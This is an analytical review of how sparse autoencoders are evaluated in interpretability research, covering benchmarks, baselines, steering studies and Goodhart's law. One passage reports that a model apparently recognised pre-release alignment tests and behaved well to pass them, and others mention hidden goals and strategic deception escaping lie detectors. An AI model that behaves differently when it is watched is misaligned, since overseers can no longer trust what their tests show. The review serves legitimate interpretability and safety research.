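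Many of these papers compare SAEs only with other SAEs, or with partly random ones. SAEBench has a non-SAE baseline for sparse probing, but it uses single channels of the residual stream, the same easy baseline that Gao and colleagues had used. These channels scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and all the SAEs did significantly better. Two of the papers on transcoders use a more demanding baseline, the model's own neurons, which need no extra training. According to their titles, those neurons are nearly as interpretable as SAE latents, and many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise". These papers are too few to represent the whole field, but they show that a researcher can adopt the new benchmarks without asking whether an SAE is needed at all.

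The clearest example comes from Google DeepMind. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, evaluated their SAEs in three main ways:

- They plotted reconstruction error and damage to the model's predictions against L0.
- They counted how often latents fire. With a strong enough penalty, they could eliminate every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.
- They calculated automated interpretability scores, which were slightly higher for latents that fired less often.

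They reported no probing, steering or unlearning scores, and no comparison with a method that doesn't use SAEs or transcoders. All six authors had signed the negative post of March 2025, six months before the paper's date, and three had co-written SAEBench. They wrote that there was still "no consensus" on a reliable measure of SAE quality, citing three papers from 2024 but not SAEBench. Five of them had made the same point about usefulness in the Gated SAE paper.

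This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because the paper accompanies a set of tools for other people and lists comparing SAEs with simple baselines on downstream tasks as an open problem. The newer evaluations had also affected how the team trained the SAEs, as the Matryoshka-style loss and the penalty on frequent latents show. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page presents Matryoshka training as a way to detect more useful concepts, but McDougall and colleagues did not report an absorption score, so their paper doesn't show how well the change worked.

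### Google DeepMind's case for practical tests

In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team set out a general standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team asks researchers to choose a real goal and then a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Proxy tasks are different from proxy metrics such as reconstruction error. A proxy task is suitable only if success on it would convince the researcher that the real goal was closer. The team thought its own SAE research in 2024 would have gone faster with such tasks.

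Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and design something more complicated only when those fail. They may explore out of curiosity, but they should set a time limit (the team aims for two weeks), then look for a task that tests what they think they have found, and move on if there is none.

The standard does not require a commercial application. A task can test understanding directly, for example by asking people to find a goal researchers have hidden in a model, or to predict which small change to a prompt will stop the model from deceiving someone. The team also warns against trusting any task for too long. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit plans to lie could score perfectly and still miss strategic deception.

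Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model often recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one. The example supports starting with simple methods, but the team says that in such work generally, it is hard to be sure that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness and not from a side effect of steering.

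One reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that this approach could steer people away from important science, because Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from smaller steps. The objection applies more strongly to the time limits than to the demand for a test, since a deep theory should also make predictions that can fail. The team accepts that attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks may pay off, but wants to judge them by what they make possible rather than by how closely they approximate the network.

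### Anthropic's criteria

Anthropic's researchers share some of these standards. Marks helped to design SAEBench, and he led the search for a hidden goal, a study that Google DeepMind recommends as an example to follow. But in their work on circuits, Anthropic researchers want to explain how a model arrives at a particular answer, and tests of detection or steering do not measure this.

For this they use cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several layers. They draw a graph of the latents that affect the model's next word, estimate each one's influence, and remove those with little influence. One way to compare two graphs is to count how many latents account for a given share of the total influence. If 20 latents account for 80% in one graph and it takes 100 in another, the first is much easier to follow.

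McDougall and colleagues used this measure in *Gemma Scope 2*. On the prompt they show, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones, in line with Anthropic's results. The measure comes closer than probing to testing what Till thought SAEs should do. But it only compares one learned set of latents with another, and a short explanation can be wrong. To check whether an explanation is correct, researchers still have to change the latents and see whether the model's answer changes as the graph predicts.

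## Whether the older measures misled researchers

A measure misleads researchers when it improves but the thing they want does not, they take the improvement for progress, and a better measure would have changed what they did. Each of these conditions can hold without the others. Which ones hold also differs between the two main older measures, interpretability scores and reconstruction at a given sparsity.

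### Interpretability scores and steering in 90 SAEs

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Xu Wang and colleagues tested directly whether more interpretable SAEs are more useful. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents. These covered five designs (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) at six levels of L0, from about 50 to 820, for one middle layer in each of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B).

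For interpretability, the team used SAEBench's automated score on 1,000 latents per SAE. For usefulness, they took 100 of those latents at random, steered with each one, and rated the answers by AxBench's rules. They then compared the two scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on pairs of SAEs. If there are no ties, it is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

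Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability score and steering performance (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In about 65% of the 4,005 possible pairs, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The relationship was strongest in very sparse SAEs. The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.35 at 80, 0.18 at both 160 and 320, and slightly negative above 500. Most researchers use L0s between 20 and 200, so the interpretability score may be a better guide in practice than the overall correlation suggests. But each of these correlations comes from only 15 SAEs, and only the one at 50 is clearly different from zero. The average across the six levels was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero, so part of the overall correlation may arise because L0 affects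 both scores. Random errors in the scores tend to weaken a correlation, though, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger.

Many latents steer badly whatever their descriptions, so the team repeated the comparison with latents chosen for their effect on the model's output. They turned up one latent at a time and measured

change = (−log p with the latent turned up) − (−log p without it)

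where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If a latent raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, the change is 0.22 − 0.69 = −0.47. The team ranked latents by the size of the change in either direction, tried several groups of latents from each SAE, and kept the group that steered best. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B and from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen. But the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22.

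The experiment shows that an SAE's average interpretability score is a poor guide to how well its best latents will steer. The team went further than this result supports, concluding that for the latents that steer best, interpretability is "at best irrelevant and potentially detrimental". They compared the steering scores of the selected latents with the interpretability score of the whole SAE, so the selected latents may have been easy to interpret. Keeping the best group also favors latents that scored well by chance, which adds noise.

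In the same data, the average steering scores across the three models before any selection were 0.169 for TopK, 0.163 for BatchTopK, 0.155 for the original ReLU design, 0.133 for JumpReLU and 0.124 for Gated. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs steered worse than ReLU SAEs on all three models, despite their better reconstruction. The differences are small, and half of the SAEs had an L0 well above the usual range. Still, there is no sign in these scores that better reconstruction made SAEs much better at steering.

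### How often the measures and the goals moved together

The 90 SAEs can be set beside earlier cases in which researchers could check an older measure against something they cared about more:

| Older measure | Goal | Did they move together? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | Steering | Weakly, and hardly at all once latents were selected for their effects | *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* |
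| Reconstruction at a given L0 | Probing on 113 datasets | Hardly: newer designs were only slightly better, which could be chance | Kantamneni and colleagues |
| Reconstruction at a given L0 | Separating concepts | Partly: newer designs beat ReLU, but Matryoshka SAEs did best despite worse reconstruction | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Loss recovered at a given L0 | Finding chess and Othello positions | Partly: the curve pointed to a good L0 but missed the benefit of more latents | Karvonen, Wright and colleagues |
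| Explained variance | Recovering known features in artificial data | No: four designs all reached 71%, but recovered between 7 and 43% of the features | Korznikov and colleagues |

Scores sometimes improved without a matching gain in usefulness. But a better reconstruction curve sometimes indicated a better SAE. In the 2024 test on facts about cities, for example, the design with the best curve also did best. Karvonen and colleagues call a good curve "necessary but not sufficient" and add that small gains on it don't necessarily produce better latents.

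### What the 2024 papers claimed and conceded

In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues did infer usefulness from a better curve. They called the curve "significant progress" and thought it was "likely to improve" work on steering models and on tracing how they compute their answers. But in the same conclusion they conceded that people's ability to interpret latents might be "only weakly correlated" with usefulness for those tasks. The 90-SAE study, which first appeared in October 2025, found a weak correlation between interpretability and usefulness for steering.

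Rajamanoharan and colleagues made a narrower claim in the JumpReLU paper, reporting "state-of-the-art reconstruction fidelity" on one language model. They reasoned that SAEs must reconstruct activations faithfully to be useful, which makes reconstruction a requirement rather than the goal. They wrote that the science of evaluating SAEs was "still in its infancy", and that it was unclear how well their own interpretability ratings reflected what makes SAEs useful.

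Gao and colleagues at OpenAI claimed that TopK gave a better tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity, but said that improving this tradeoff was not the end goal. They also thought much more could be done to find out which measures best track usefulness in applications.

All three teams therefore knew that reconstruction was a proxy, and said so. However, the abstracts of the two Google DeepMind papers report the gains but not the doubts, which appear later in the text. Someone who read only the abstracts and looked at the plots would have seen better reconstruction and similar interpretability, but no warning that these results might not make SAEs more useful.

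There is less evidence that researchers forgot that reconstruction was a proxy. Karvonen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many researchers had defaulted to the curve "despite its known limitations" because each alternative covered only one aspect of an SAE. If so, researchers mostly knew about the problem and used the curve anyway. Kantamneni and Engels had hoped that newer SAEs would at least be better at probing than older ones, but they tested this instead of relying on the curve.

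Some of the high expectations had little to do with any measure. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's negative results, Marks suggested that many people had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. Marks thought they should now lower their expectations considerably. They had good reason to care about reconstruction, since an account that leaves out much of a model's activity can't be exhaustive. But better reconstruction could at most have encouraged them, because they already believed such an account was achievable.

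### What better measures would have changed

Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had put too much effort into SAEs, because so much effort had made most sense while people hoped that SAEs would transform interpretability. They did not estimate how much work had gone into SAEs or what the same people could have achieved elsewhere, so their judgement is informed but hard to check.

Tests of usefulness led some researchers, including Google DeepMind's team, to change what they worked on. One commenter on the team's post reported having done little mechanistic interpretability since running some early experiments, and thought SAEs were still underperforming relative to the field's investment. Similar results a year earlier might have led researchers to change their work sooner.

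Researchers could have got such results earlier. Linear probes had existed since 2016, and Google DeepMind's test needed only about 9,000 labelled requests, an SAE and a standard classifier. The lack of a benchmark like SAEBench therefore doesn't explain why so few people compared SAEs with simpler tools in 2023 and early 2024.

The older measures are easier to defend as a way of choosing between SAE designs. Designs tuned for reconstruction beat the original ReLU design on five of SAEBench's eight measures. Three of those five are weak evidence, because loss recovered itself measures reconstruction and Chanin's audit later advised against using SCR and TPP. The other two, absorption and RAVEL, test whether latents separate concepts properly. None of the designs had been trained directly to do that, so researchers who relied on the older measures did make some real progress.

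Reconstruction also matters more for tracing a model's computation than for detection or steering. The activations x can be written as

x = x̂ + error

The latents describe only the reconstruction, x̂, but the rest of the model uses all of x. If an SAE explains 70% of the variance, the other 30% is in the error, which no latent describes and which may contain the information that determines the model's answer. A researcher looking for new hypotheses can accept such gaps, because a partial list of latents may still suggest something worth testing. But a researcher who wants to show that a model is not planning to deceive anyone can't rule out that the error contains such a plan.

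Researchers also had no reliable, low-compute alternative for ranking similar designs. The closest was Gao and colleagues' probe test on 61 datasets, which took little compute but was noisy. The newer measures haven't fully solved this problem. Chanin found that none of them, including the 113-dataset version of sparse probing, distinguished SAEs during training as clearly and steadily as squared error did. Even with today's measures, designers in 2024 would probably still have used reconstruction for most everyday decisions.

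Better measures would probably have drawn attention to absorption only slightly sooner. They might have saved researchers a few months of work on the curve. Chanin and colleagues described absorption in September 2024, two months after the JumpReLU paper, and Bussmann and colleagues posted the first version of Matryoshka SAEs that December. An early comparison with linear probes could have mattered more, because it bears on how much effort to put into SAEs. Even then, some people would have had good reason to continue. Kantamneni and Engels point out that many great scientific advances took years to pay off, and they think it reasonable to pursue a promising idea for better SAEs, as long as nobody confuses this with believing that current SAEs work well.

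### Goodhart's law

People usually state Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This can happen in several ways:

- **Regressional:** Scores contain some luck, so whoever picks the highest score partly picks the luckiest result.
- **Extremal:** The measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values.
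- **Causal:** People raise the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like someone who warms a thermometer in the hope of heating the room.
- **Adversarial:** People with other aims deliberately game the measure.

The causal form fits the reconstruction curve best. An SAE that found all of a model's true features would reconstruct its activations well, so good reconstruction is some evidence of good latents. But an SAE can also improve its position on the curve through absorption, or by merging features that often occur together, without bringing its latents closer to the true features. The imaginary SAE with unlimited latents fits the extremal form, but no real SAE comes near it. There is no sign that anyone gamed the curve on purpose.

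Even the causal form of Goodhart's law fits only loosely, because the law is about measures that worked until people made them targets. SAE training has aimed at accurate and sparse reconstruction from the beginning, and nobody checked in 2023 how closely the sparsity-reconstruction curve tracked usefulness, so it may always have been a weak guide. The fall in correlation from 0.30 to 0.08 among the 90 SAEs isn't an example of the law either, because the team selected latents for steering, not interpretability.

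### Whether the newer measures carry the same risk

The newer measures are vulnerable to the regressional form because many are noisy. Given the noise Chanin measured in sparse probing with one latent, a researcher who tests four equally good SAEs once each will get a best score about 0.009 too high on average. Other researchers may then build on a design that only scored well by luck. Authors can also choose which of many scores to emphasise. Among Chanin's similar SAEs, the rankings from different measures hardly matched, so a new design that is no better than the old one will probably still score higher on at least one measure.

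A change to an autoencoder could also raise its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Sparse probing ignores the decoder, so a change that improves only the encoder can raise the score while the decoder directions people would use for steering stay poor. SAEBench measures absorption only for the first letters of words, and a design might reduce absorption there more than it does for concepts such as deception.

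The risk will grow if researchers follow Kantamneni and Engels' suggestion and train SAEs directly for downstream tasks. They note that Goodfire has already prioritized steering in its recent releases. Such training may well produce more useful SAEs. But if developers train an SAE on the 113 probing datasets, its scores on them will no longer be good evidence of how it would do on other tasks. Researchers would have to keep some tasks back for testing.

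A strong baseline reduces these risks, because an SAE then gets credit only for doing better than a simpler method. Weak baselines can make practical tests as misleading as the older measures, as Kantamneni and Engels found with their early results. Even a strong baseline can't make up for a task that differs too much from the real problem. A linear probe was nearly perfect at detecting harmful requests in Google DeepMind's test, but a simple probe for detecting cyberattacks later missed almost every attack in very long prompts.
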